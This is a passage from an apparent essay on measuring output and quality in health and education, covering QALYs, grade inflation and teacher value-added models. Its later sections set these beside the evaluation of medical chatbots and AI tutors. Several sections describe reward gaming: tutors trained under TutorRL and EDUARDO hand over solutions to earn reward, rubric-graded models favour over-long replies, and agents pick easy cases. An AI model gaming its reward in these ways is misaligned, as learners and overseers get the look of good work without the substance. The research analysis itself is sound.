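Suppose a practice holds 1,000 consultations, 200 of them with such patients. If 120 of the 200 meet the target, output is 1,036 units. If 140 meet it the next year, output is 1,042, a rise of 0.6 per cent with no extra consultations.

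The readings come from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays practices for meeting targets. The advantage is that almost every practice records them, but the people who record the readings are also paid according to them. A doctor who sees a reading of 152 has a reason to treat the patient, and also a reason to repeat the reading until it comes out at 149, and both would appear as better care.

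The ONS has tied its GP adjustment more closely to the payment scheme. It used to give each indicator equal weight, but since spring 2024 it has weighted them by their points in the scheme, reasoning that the points show how much the NHS values each one. It has also added indicators for asthma and diabetes.

York has instead left the blood pressure indicators out of its main estimates. The scheme's definitions changed in 2019/20, and during the pandemic the government protected practices' income whatever they achieved. It lifted the protection in 2022/23 and restored it in 2023/24. Practices' records are not comparable between years when income depended on them and years when it didn't. When Castelli and colleagues put the indicators back as a check, growth in GP output rose from 2.63 to 2.79 per cent in their table, although their text gives the effect as about one percentage point.

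The only remaining adjustment in York's GP estimate is for waiting, and it has a large effect. The 80th-percentile wait for face-to-face appointments rose from 13.2 to 15.5 days. Waits for telephone appointments and home visits also lengthened, and adjusting for all these waits reduced output growth from 4.13 to 2.15 per cent. About two extra days' wait to see a GP accounted for most of that reduction of nearly two percentage points, whereas ten extra days' wait for a hospital specialist reduced growth by only a twentieth of a point. It is hard to believe that patients' own priorities differ by that much.

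The ONS also includes what patients thought of their care, which the York formula leaves out. ONS (2021) lists patient experience surveys among its quality measures, and the ONS has since found a usable survey for general practice and dentistry.

### Objections to the QALY

Most critics of the QALY object to its use in deciding which treatments a health service will fund. Some of their objections also apply to its use in measuring output.

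The most serious objection concerns disability. Suppose two people need the same life-saving operation and each would then live ten years, one in full health and the other with a spinal injury that gives a score of 0.6. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second produces 6. In *QALYfying the Value of Life*, John Harris (1987) argued that choosing patients by QALYs punishes disabled people twice, because they have the disability and then get lower priority for treatment as a result.

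Peter Singer and colleagues (1995) replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produced the most healthy life overall. The critics also face a logical difficulty, because if a year with a spinal injury counts as a full year, curing the injury adds nothing, and few disabled people would want a health service to conclude that.

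One compromise is to count every added year of life equally, whoever gains it, and to use health scores only for improvements in health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, publishes such a measure alongside the QALY. The measure removes the bias against saving disabled people's lives, but it ignores differences in health during the years a treatment adds.

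A related complaint is that the scores come from the public, who often imagine a disability to be worse than the people living with it report. Using patients' scores would correct this but make treatments look less valuable, because patients who have adapted to a condition score their health higher, which leaves less room for improvement.

QALYs also favour the young. A year in good health counts the same at 80 as at 30, but the young have more years to gain. Harris objected that an old person may want to go on living just as much as a young one. Alan Williams (1997), a York economist who helped to develop the QALY, defended some preference for the young with the "fair innings" argument: someone who dies at 30 has been deprived of the long life that someone who dies at 85 has had.

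A health score omits much of what patients value. EQ-5D has no question about dignity, or about whether anyone explained what was happening. Bojke and colleagues accept that people care about how they are treated as well as the result, so they shortlisted up to 17 further indicators. Other researchers have developed questionnaires covering independence and relationships. But each added measure needs a weight, and the evidence for those weights is usually weaker than the evidence for the health scores.

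The disability objection is weaker against an output statistic than against a funding rule, because York compares each type of treatment with itself a year earlier and nobody is refused care as a result. The age objection still applies, since the life expectancy term gives a hospital more credit when its patients are younger. Both objections would apply in full to an AI agent that allocates appointments.

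### How graders score medical AI

Developers of medical AI face a harder version of the York team's problem. They want to know whether a chatbot's advice improves health, but they usually have only the text of the advice. Early tests used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which have right answers but bear little resemblance to what a worried person types on a phone. In many newer tests, a person or another model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

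The best-known example is *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. A group of 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote criteria for each conversation, more than 48,000 in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

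Suppose a man describes sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining why, and 4 for asking what medicines he takes. It deducts 8 for advising him to wait and see. A reply that tells him to call an ambulance and asks what medicines he takes, but suggests waiting an hour first, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, or 30 per cent.

Arora and colleagues found that the grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria properly, but not that meeting them leads to better health. The points are based on doctors' opinions about what matters in a reply, not on what happened to patients. In that respect they resemble York's 0.8 and 0.4, although far more expert work went into the points.

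Scores have risen quickly. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the best model scored 32 per cent when the test came out in May 2025, and GPT-5 scored 46 per cent three months later.

In *First, Do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to measuring effects on patients by scoring advice on the harm it could cause, although they were still judging text. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help, and had experts rate the possible actions. Among 31 models, the worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22 per cent of cases. Around three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test.

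Rubrics can also serve as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a short rubric for each medical question, guided by a reference answer. A second model checked each answer from the model being trained against the rubric, and the weighted total became the reward. On HealthBench questions, the trained model scored more than a quarter higher than one whose grader gave each answer only an overall mark.

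That result shows that itemised criteria make a better training signal than a general impression. But the test also used a rubric, graded by a model, so it could not detect habits that score well on rubrics in general. One likely habit is saying too much. A reply that covers every possibility meets more criteria than a short one, but a frightened patient may miss the one sentence that matters. A rubric can include a penalty for length, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

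### From good answers to healthier patients

A good answer helps only if somebody acts on it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, which was no better than the control group. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the correct suggestion from the several they received.

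The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But the study identifies a loss that grading single replies to well-written questions cannot detect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the largest test with real patients, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked clinicians' notes as they worked, interrupting them only when it found a possible serious error. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without it, over 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

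The clinics also contacted patients afterwards to ask how they were. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The tool may still have helped patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a valuable tool can change the result for only a few of them. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent, and more than that because each clinician treats many patients. The reviewers' ratings needed far fewer visits, but they depended on what clinicians had written down, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

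Measuring something closer to an outcome took about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up in Sweden's MASAI trial, whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned the women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of an AI system, which was used to determine whether a scan needed one reader or two. They then counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, often because the earlier scan missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but the difference was too small to show that the AI was better.

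## What shows that a pupil has learned something?

A pupil is a poor judge of how much she has learned, unlike a hospital patient asked whether her knee still hurts, so teachers and statisticians infer it from her test results. The inference fails if the marking becomes more generous, or if she can pass without knowing the material. British statisticians have long struggled with changes in marking. Developers of AI tutors have to worry about pupils passing without knowing the material, because a tutor can do the work for them.

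### Better grades as more output

The ONS adjusts its count of pupils for quality mainly with exam results. For secondary schools it relies on GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. According to the UK Statistics Authority, this assumes that output rises when pupils get higher grades, just as it would if a school taught more pupils to the same standard.

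Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, and their average grade rises from 5.0 to 5.1 on England's scale of 1 to 9. That is a 2 per cent increase, so the school gets credit for 2 per cent more output, as if it had taught 20 extra pupils. (In practice the ONS spreads each exam result over several school years, so the effect in any one year is smaller.)

The 2 per cent depends on how the grades are numbered. If the same nine grades ran from 11 to 19, the same improvement would raise the average from 15.0 to 15.1, or 0.7 per cent. A QALY has a defined zero, which is death, but no exam grade marks the point at which a pupil knows nothing, so a percentage change in grades has no natural meaning.

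### When the grading changes

Grades can rise because pupils know more, or because examiners give higher grades for the same knowledge. The UK Statistics Authority compares the second case, grade inflation, to a change in price. Statisticians normally remove price rises from output figures, but they have no routine way to remove grade inflation.

From 1997 to 2010, the number of pupils with the highest grades rose. The Education Act 2011 then gave Ofqual, England's exam regulator, the power and duty to keep standards consistent from year to year. Ofqual looks at how well each year group did at primary school and expects the spread of grades to change little unless there is evidence that pupils have improved. From 2012 to 2024, top grades increased much more slowly.

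The productivity figures moved with the grades. Before the 2025 review, they suggested that education productivity had grown faster under the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010 than under the Conservative-led governments that followed. The UK Statistics Authority calls this reading an "unhelpful simplification", because the grading rules changed in between.

The grades alone cannot show whether schools improved quickly and then slowed down, or improved at a steady rate while grading became looser and then tighter. The newer policy also carries the opposite risk. If secondary schools teach better but their pupils arrive from primary school no better prepared, the grades will not show the improvement unless Ofqual has separate evidence of it.

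The UK Statistics Authority left the series as it was. It noted that nobody outside had raised a concern, and recommended that the ONS ask academic researchers whether the effect is large enough to matter. The absence of outside concerns is a weak reason to leave the problem alone, since people can easily use the figures to compare governments.

AI developers create the same problem when they replace the model that grades an agent's answers. If the new model is more lenient, scores rise even though the agent has not changed. But developers can regrade the old answers with the new model and measure the difference. Exam boards would find that much harder, because the syllabus and the questions change too.

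### A test that does not count

When the government cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, teachers in England assessed their own pupils' GCSE grades. The ONS did not trust those grades, because teachers might have been generous, so it turned to published estimates of how many months of learning pupils had lost. The UK Statistics Authority later rejected these estimates, partly because the ONS had already reduced its measure of output to allow for lost teaching hours and risked counting the same damage twice.

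Instead, it chose the National Reference Test, which Ofqual introduced in 2017 to track standards over time. In a representative sample of 300 of England's 3,452 secondary schools, pupils about to sit their GCSEs take a short test in English and maths.

The test fixes a standard in its first year. Suppose 70 per cent of pupils got at least a grade 4 in GCSE maths in 2017. Ofqual finds the level of performance that 70 per cent of that year's test-takers reached, and treats it as the grade 4 standard from then on. If 72 per cent reach it in a later year, pupils have improved, whatever has happened to GCSE grades.

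Ofqual publishes only national results from the test. No pupil receives a grade and no school receives a score, so neither gains anything by preparing for it, and teachers have no marks to inflate. In AI terms, the test is a held-out measure, which carries no reward and is kept separate from what people are trying to improve. But pupils also have little reason to try hard. If they try less hard one year than the year before, the results fall even if they know just as much.

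The test also takes place only in England and covers only two subjects, whereas the usual GCSE measure averages grades across eight. The ONS still used it to fill gaps in the data for the rest of the UK and for primary schools. Its own analysis had shown that the test's trends did not match those in primary schools, but the UK Statistics Authority found nothing better. For colleges that teach 16- to 19-year-olds, it recommended assuming no change in attainment for several years.

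### What grades leave out

Schools are supposed to do more than prepare pupils for exams. The ONS used to allow for this with one extra measure, the rate of bullying. The UK Statistics Authority replaced it with a broader measure of well-being from a national household survey that asks pupils how they feel about their school and their schoolwork. Pupils answer each question on a scale from 1 (completely happy) to 7 (completely unhappy), and those who answer 1, 2 or 3 to both count as happy.

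This cut-off gives odd results. A school that helps a miserable pupil move from 7 to 4 on both questions gets no credit, while one that moves a pupil from 4 to 3 gets full credit. Pupils' answers also depend on what happens at home, which is one reason the ONS gives well-being only a small weight.

Behaviour and persistence matter too, and a teacher can improve them without raising test scores. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist C. Kirabo Jackson used records of ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina, aged about 14 and 15, to estimate each teacher's effect on test scores and, separately, on an index of behaviour. The index combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils moved up to the next year on time.

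Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour were only weakly related, so many teachers who did little to raise test scores greatly improved behaviour. Their effects on behaviour predicted whether pupils later finished high school better than their effects on test scores did. Using both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with test scores alone.

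Jackson's index was informative partly because nobody had a reason to manipulate it. That would change if an education ministry added it to teachers' targets. A teacher can raise course grades by marking generously, and a school can reduce suspensions by ignoring bad behaviour.

Later earnings are another possible measure, with the advantage that they reflect anything a school does that employers value. The UK Statistics Authority considered them and recommended more research. One obstacle is that a qualification can raise pay either because the pupil learned something useful or only because it shows employers that she was already able, which economists call signalling. In the second case, the school has not produced the ability that employers pay for. Earnings would also reflect the work of private tutors, whom some parents hire. A pupil who leaves school this year will not have a full record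 of lifetime earnings until about the 2070s.

### Why a tutor learns to give the answer

Developers of AI tutors have one advantage over statisticians, because they can test a pupil before and after every lesson. The obvious choice is to reward the tutor if the pupil can now solve the problem that the lesson was about. If the problem is 3x + 5 = 20, the quickest way for the tutor to earn the reward is to write that x is 5 and let the pupil copy it. Asking her what she would get if she took 5 from both sides takes longer, and she might still get the answer wrong.

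*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes this flaw in TutorRL, an earlier training method. TutorRL tested a simulated student on the tutored problem with the tutor's words still in view. Its developers added a penalty for giving away the answer, but the penalty worked against the reward, and the tutor's behaviour depended on the balance between them. When Macina and colleagues tested a TutorRL model, it gave away the solution in 83 per cent of dialogues.

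Their own method, EDUARDO, appeared in October 2026. The student is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers do not tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are its own. Each training lesson has four steps:

1. Before training starts, the student attempts a new problem 16 times without help. The share of correct answers is its starting score.
2. The tutor and the student discuss a different problem that uses the same method, for up to 22 turns.
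3. The program hides everything the tutor wrote. The student then attempts the new problem 16 more times, with only its own side of the conversation to refer to.
4. A second language model applies two pass-or-fail tests, or gates. Everything the tutor stated must be true, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. If it fails either gate, it gets a fixed penalty whatever the student learned.

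A tutor that passes both gates earns a reward for the student's improvement. If p₀ is the share of correct answers before the lesson and p₁ the share after it, the normalised gain is

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The gain, g, is the student's improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. A student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has gained 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, so g is 0.5. If the student gets worse, g is simply the later score minus the earlier one. The program also reduces positive rewards when the tutor's replies or hidden reasoning run too long.

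Dividing by the room for improvement stops the tutor from earning more just because a problem left more to learn. It also involves a value judgement. The tutor earns 0.5 both for a student who goes from 0.9 to 0.95 and for one who goes from 0 to 0.5, although the first now solves only one more problem out of twenty and the second solves ten more.

### What the gates did

The new problem and the hidden words might be enough, since an answer to the old problem doesn't help with the new one. Macina and colleagues tested this by training a small version of the tutor with parts of the method removed.

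| Version of the tutor | Gain on new problems | Dialogues in which it handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Reward based on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave the solution in 61 per cent of dialogues, yet the student's gain was almost the same. The program hides the tutor's words but not the student's, so a student that copies out a full solution can still refer to it as a worked example. The tutor therefore got no extra reward for giving the answer, but no penalty either. Language models already tend to answer questions, and training does not remove a tendency that it does not penalise.

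The gates penalised giving away the solution, but the small tutor still did so in 31 per cent of dialogues. The largest version did so in only 9 per cent, the same as before training. A further test left the tutor's words visible, but its result is hard to interpret because 40 per cent of the dialogues were cut short.

The largest tutor learned some good habits that the reward didn't specify. It asked the student to justify a step in 22 per cent of its teaching moves, up from 9 per cent, and asked guiding questions in 41 per cent, up from 23 per cent. This makes sense, because only what the student wrote could help in the final test.

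After training, EDUARDO also no longer asked the student to work independently, whereas human tutors often withdraw their help gradually until the pupil works alone. A pupil who struggles alone with today's problem may do better next week, but the reward covered only one conversation about one problem, so the tutor lost time by stepping back and earned nothing for any later improvement. Adding another gate would not fix this. The developers would have to reward the tutor for a whole series of lessons, which would take much more computing and make it harder to tell which lesson had helped.

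Encouragement stayed at about 2 per cent of the tutor's moves because the reward did not depend on it. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having a model grade each dialogue on eight qualities, including emotional support and not giving away the answer. Their tutor's score for not giving away the answer rose from 41 to 77 out of 100. This covers more of what good teachers do, but it rewards conversations that look like good teaching without directly testing whether the student has learned.

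### A student who cannot forget

EDUARDO's student does not learn in the ordinary sense either. The researchers keep its internal settings fixed, so a lesson only gives it more text to refer to. The final test measures whether that text is useful to the student. It cannot show whether a child would remember the method the following week.

Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a language model does not have a child's limited working memory, feelings or typical misconceptions. A tutor that trains with only one simulated student may learn to correct that student's particular mistakes. The comparison in the table comes from one training run per version, at the smallest size.

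The simulated gain was also a poor measure of the difference between good and bad tutors. Models that gave away the solution in 83 to 93 per cent of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while the competent tutors all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain came from the student's own attempts. The researchers therefore based their claims about teaching quality on separate benchmarks, in which other models graded the tutors' replies.

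A more realistic simulated student might help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English and maths. Their chess simulators chose the same move as the real player 51 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 when asked to imitate the player. They then trained two chess tutors, one with a StudentSim simulator as the student and one with GPT-5.4. Human experts preferred the tutor trained with the StudentSim simulator.

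StudentSim's other measure is less convincing. It scores how often a simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor's explanation, and the chess simulators scored 91 per cent. But for chess and maths, a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, so the real learners never saw them. Nobody knows whether those learners would have corrected 91 per cent of their mistakes. A simulator that corrected its answer after every explanation would score perfectly, though few real pupils would do the same.

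### Trials with human pupils

Few researchers have tested whether people learn from AI tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models. In 77, researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching, for example by having people or models rate the replies. Only ten measured human learning, and just one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the other studies had different aims, such as building better simulated students.

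*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

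KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more. When all the pupils then took a test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

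A developer who rewarded practice scores would have preferred both chatbots to the textbook, even though one of them, GPT Base, lowered test results. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used it as a "crutch". The other chatbot more than doubled the number of correct practice answers, and its hints prevented most of the harm, but it did not improve test results.

AI help may also make people less persistent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people did better at maths and reading with AI, but then gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work alone. The paper also uses data from a commercial learning platform to argue that students have spent less time on problems that AI can easily solve, and learned less from them.

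An unrestricted chatbot does not always do harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some students, chosen at random, use AI and gave them GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without help.

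The students who could use AI scored 63.5 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others. That difference, 0.28 standard deviations, is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. The students who had used AI were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead a week later, and they also wrote better essays without AI. However, the first test had only five questions, so the average gain on it was about a third of a question.

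The benefit seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. Most asked it to explain things, and they did well on both tests. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the Turkish results, but it is weak evidence by itself because students chose how to use the chatbot, and only 9 per cent of users, probably six or seven people, relied on it mainly to do the writing.

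A larger university trial had a much worse result. In autumn 2025, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The trial covered 2,379 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* compared sections of the same course and found that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the online course platform by 0.90.

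That is a large loss, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. But the estimate is less certain than you would expect from the number of students, because Liu assigned instructors rather than individual students, so a few unusual classes could have a big effect. The instructors also knew whether they had the assistant, and final grades are a less reliable measure than a common test that someone else marks.

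Specialised AI tutors have done better in some trials, though the results depend heavily on what they are compared with. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils got help by text chat from human tutors, and others from LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching, whose messages human tutors checked. Pupils who had used LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those helped by human tutors alone.

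This tests whether pupils can apply what they learned to something new, which practice scores cannot show. But the trial was small, and typing to a human tutor differs from sitting beside one. In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

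Outside a short experiment, many pupils barely use their AI tutor. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils in daily remedial maths sessions used the online learning site Khan Academy. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was set to coach them instead of giving answers. Adak and colleagues conclude from the research on Khanmigo that long-term access did not automatically lead to much real tutoring.

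Low use also makes results hard to interpret. Barshay describes another of Liu's studies, in which 6,000 Arizona middle-school pupils had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Only 6 per cent used it for half an hour a week or more. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less. But nobody assigned them to use it more, and they may have been keener on maths.

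Reviews of the whole field reach a similarly mixed conclusion. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that students did better while they had AI, but that results varied once they worked without it. That edition included only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, but by November the AI Hub for Education's update had 52. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports that a new review found the more favourable summaries fatally flawed.

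A trial by Chung and colleagues (2026) comes closest to combining a fast training signal with a slow test of learning. All the high-school pupils in a five-month Python course had the same AI tutor. For one group, a reinforcement-learning system chose each pupil's next practice problem and adjusted its difficulty according to how the pupil was working. The other group got the problems in a fixed order. The system could use information from every practice session, while the researchers judged it by a final exam that pupils took without AI. The group with adaptive problems did better on the exam.

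## How much of the result did the service cause?

Pupils who use an AI tutor a lot may do well because the tutor helps them, or because they were already keen on the subject. Under Atkinson's principle B, which the UK Statistics Authority reaffirmed in 2025, a service should get credit only for the part of an outcome that it caused.

A service's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Watson and colleagues warn that statisticians who give a service too much credit inflate its measured productivity.

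### Comparing before with after

Health economists get round this by comparing patients' health before and after treatment. Bojke and colleagues noted that this works for measuring growth only if the untreated course of the illness stays constant.

Suppose patients with back pain have a health score of 0.5 before physiotherapy and 0.8 after it, but would have recovered to 0.7 without it. A before-and-after comparison gives an improvement of 0.3, three times the clinic's true contribution of 0.1. If next year's patients reach 0.81 and the other two scores stay the same, the comparison correctly shows an increase of 0.01 in the clinic's contribution, but gives its growth as about 3 per cent instead of 10.

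The method fails when recovery without treatment changes. If next year's injuries heal faster, so that untreated patients reach 0.75 and treated ones 0.82, the before-and-after gain rises from 0.30 to 0.32 even though the clinic's true contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

For a national statistic, it is often fair to assume that the untreated course of a condition is stable. That assumption is poor for an AI agent that chooses which patients to treat, because if the agent is rewarded for the change in health, its best strategy is to pick people whose backs are about to heal anyway.

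### What a teacher adds

Education researchers estimate the counterfactual from other pupils. A value-added model predicts how well each pupil would do with an average teacher, and treats the rest as a clue to the actual teacher's effect. In a simple form,

A = βP + γX + μ + ε

where A is the pupil's test score this year, P is last year's score, X is a measure of background such as family income, μ is the teacher's effect, and ε is everything else. The researcher estimates β and γ from many pupils' records.

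If the model predicts that a class will average 60 points and it averages 64, the gap is 4 points. Some of that gap is luck, so researchers shrink the estimate towards zero. If past records show that half of the variation in such gaps lasts from year to year, they put the teacher's effect at 2 points.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, divides the gap into four parts. One is the teacher's true effect. Another is noise, such as a dog barking on the day of the test. The other two are errors that come from how schools assign pupils to classes. One affects only this year's class, and the other lasts because the teacher gets the same kind of pupil every year. Averaging over several years removes the noise and the one-year error, but not the lasting one. For example, a teacher who is good at calming restless children may be given them every year, and if the model has no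 data on restlessness, she will always look worse than she is.

### The dispute over sorting

Economists disagree about the size of that lasting error. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, defend a test they first published in 2014. They used school and tax records from New York City to see what happened when teachers joined or left a grade. If a teacher with high value-added leaves the fourth grade, the next fourth-graders should score lower by the amount the model predicts, provided they are otherwise like the children before them.

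The prediction was almost exactly right. Scores changed by 0.96 points for each point of predicted change, a ratio statistically indistinguishable from 1. Chetty and his co-authors also found that pupils whose teachers had high value-added were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults.

Rothstein repeated the test with records from North Carolina and got 1.03. He then replaced the pupils' scores with their scores from the year before. A teacher who arrives in September cannot have changed last June's results, so the relationship should have been zero, but it was 0.14. Where the teachers' measured performance had improved, the pupils had already been better prepared.

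After allowing for this and adding back classrooms that the original study left out, Rothstein put the figure at about 0.85. Controlling for differences between pupils also reduced the estimates of long-run effects by 33 to 80 per cent.

Chetty and colleagues replied that last year's scores can't be used to check for sorting, because value-added is calculated from past scores. If a teacher moves up from third to fourth grade with some of her pupils, a lucky third-grade year raises both her value-added and those pupils' earlier scores, even without sorting. When the researchers excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the relationship in New York fell from 0.17 to 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also reproduced Rothstein's results in simulated data that contained no sorting.

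That reply does not explain the relationship Rothstein also found with free school meals, race and ethnicity, none of which is calculated from test scores. Chetty and colleagues answer that they found no such pattern in New York when they looked at parents' income. Perhaps schools in the two places assign pupils differently.

Other studies mostly find that the bias is small if the model is good enough. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *An Extended Analysis of the Rothstein Critique*, examined an earlier version of Rothstein's argument and found severe bias in some models. The bias was no longer statistically significant in a sufficiently complex model that followed teachers over several years, but a teacher in her first year doesn't have that much data. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, repeated the teacher-switching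 test and found no bias. *A Framework for Using Value-Added in Regressions* (2021) reports that better pupils get slightly better teachers, and favours Chetty's way of estimating value-added over the main alternative.

The two sides never agreed on how to interpret the results, but their numbers are close. Chetty and colleagues calculate that the estimates imply that between 86 and 96 per cent of the differences in value-added reflect real effects on test scores. Any figure in that range gives the same answer to a government that wants to know whether hiring teachers with higher value-added would help pupils on average.

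Individual teachers have more reason to worry. The switching test measures average error, and Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how wrong one teacher's score might be. Rothstein estimates that the lasting errors vary 10 to 35 per cent as much as teachers' true effects. He also warns that if pay depends on value-added, teachers will try to influence which pupils they get.

Rothstein's check is worth using for AI because it takes little effort. Before comparing two benefits agents, an office could test whether they "affect" something that neither could have changed, such as how many documents claimants had supplied by first contact. If one agent's claimants were better organised from the start, the comparison is unfair. The objection about shared data matters less here because the office would not calculate the agents' scores from those documents.

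### Small numbers

Even with no sorting, a score can be mostly luck. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) studied the tests that American states used to reward and punish schools. The median elementary school had only 69 pupils per grade, so a few unusually able or disruptive children could shift its average.

They measured the luck by checking whether changes in scores reversed the following year. If scores were pure noise, with results e₁, e₂ and e₃ in three successive years, the first change would be e₂ − e₁ and the second e₃ − e₂. A high e₂ would raise the first change and lower the second, giving a correlation of −0.5 between them. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, which is 74 per cent of −0.5, so about three-quarters of the variation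 in year-to-year changes was temporary.

Measures designed to isolate more of the school's own contribution are noisier. In the smallest fifth of schools, temporary factors made up 27 per cent of the variation in average scores, but 56 per cent of the variation in pupils' average gains since the previous year. Subtracting last year's score removes the large, stable differences in pupils' backgrounds but not the noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation that remains.

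North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet to the 25 schools with the largest gains. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times more likely to win than the largest tenth. At the other end, all but one of the elementary schools that received a state assistance team were among the smallest four-tenths. Small schools appeared at both extremes because their averages swing further in both directions. Kane and Staiger found that a weighted average of several years' scores more than doubled the power to predict a school's later performance, compared with a single year's scores.

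Developers who test AI agents on a few dozen cases have the same problem. An agent that decides 80 per cent of claims correctly in the long run will usually score between 71 and 89 per cent on a sample of 69. If a developer tests twenty equally good versions on separate samples of that size, the top scorer will get about 89 per cent by luck, and the developer will probably release it as an improvement.

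### Agents that get the easy cases

The usual correction for unequal caseloads is case-mix adjustment, which compares a provider's results with those expected for the same kinds of case. A value-added model, for example, uses pupils' earlier scores to describe the case mix. Here are two hypothetical benefits agents in an office where past accuracy was 95 per cent on simple claims and 55 per cent on complex ones.

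| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims decided correctly | 76 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Complex claims decided correctly | 10 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| All claims decided correctly | 86 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Expected for this mix of claims | 87 | 63 |
| Difference from expected | −1 | +5 |

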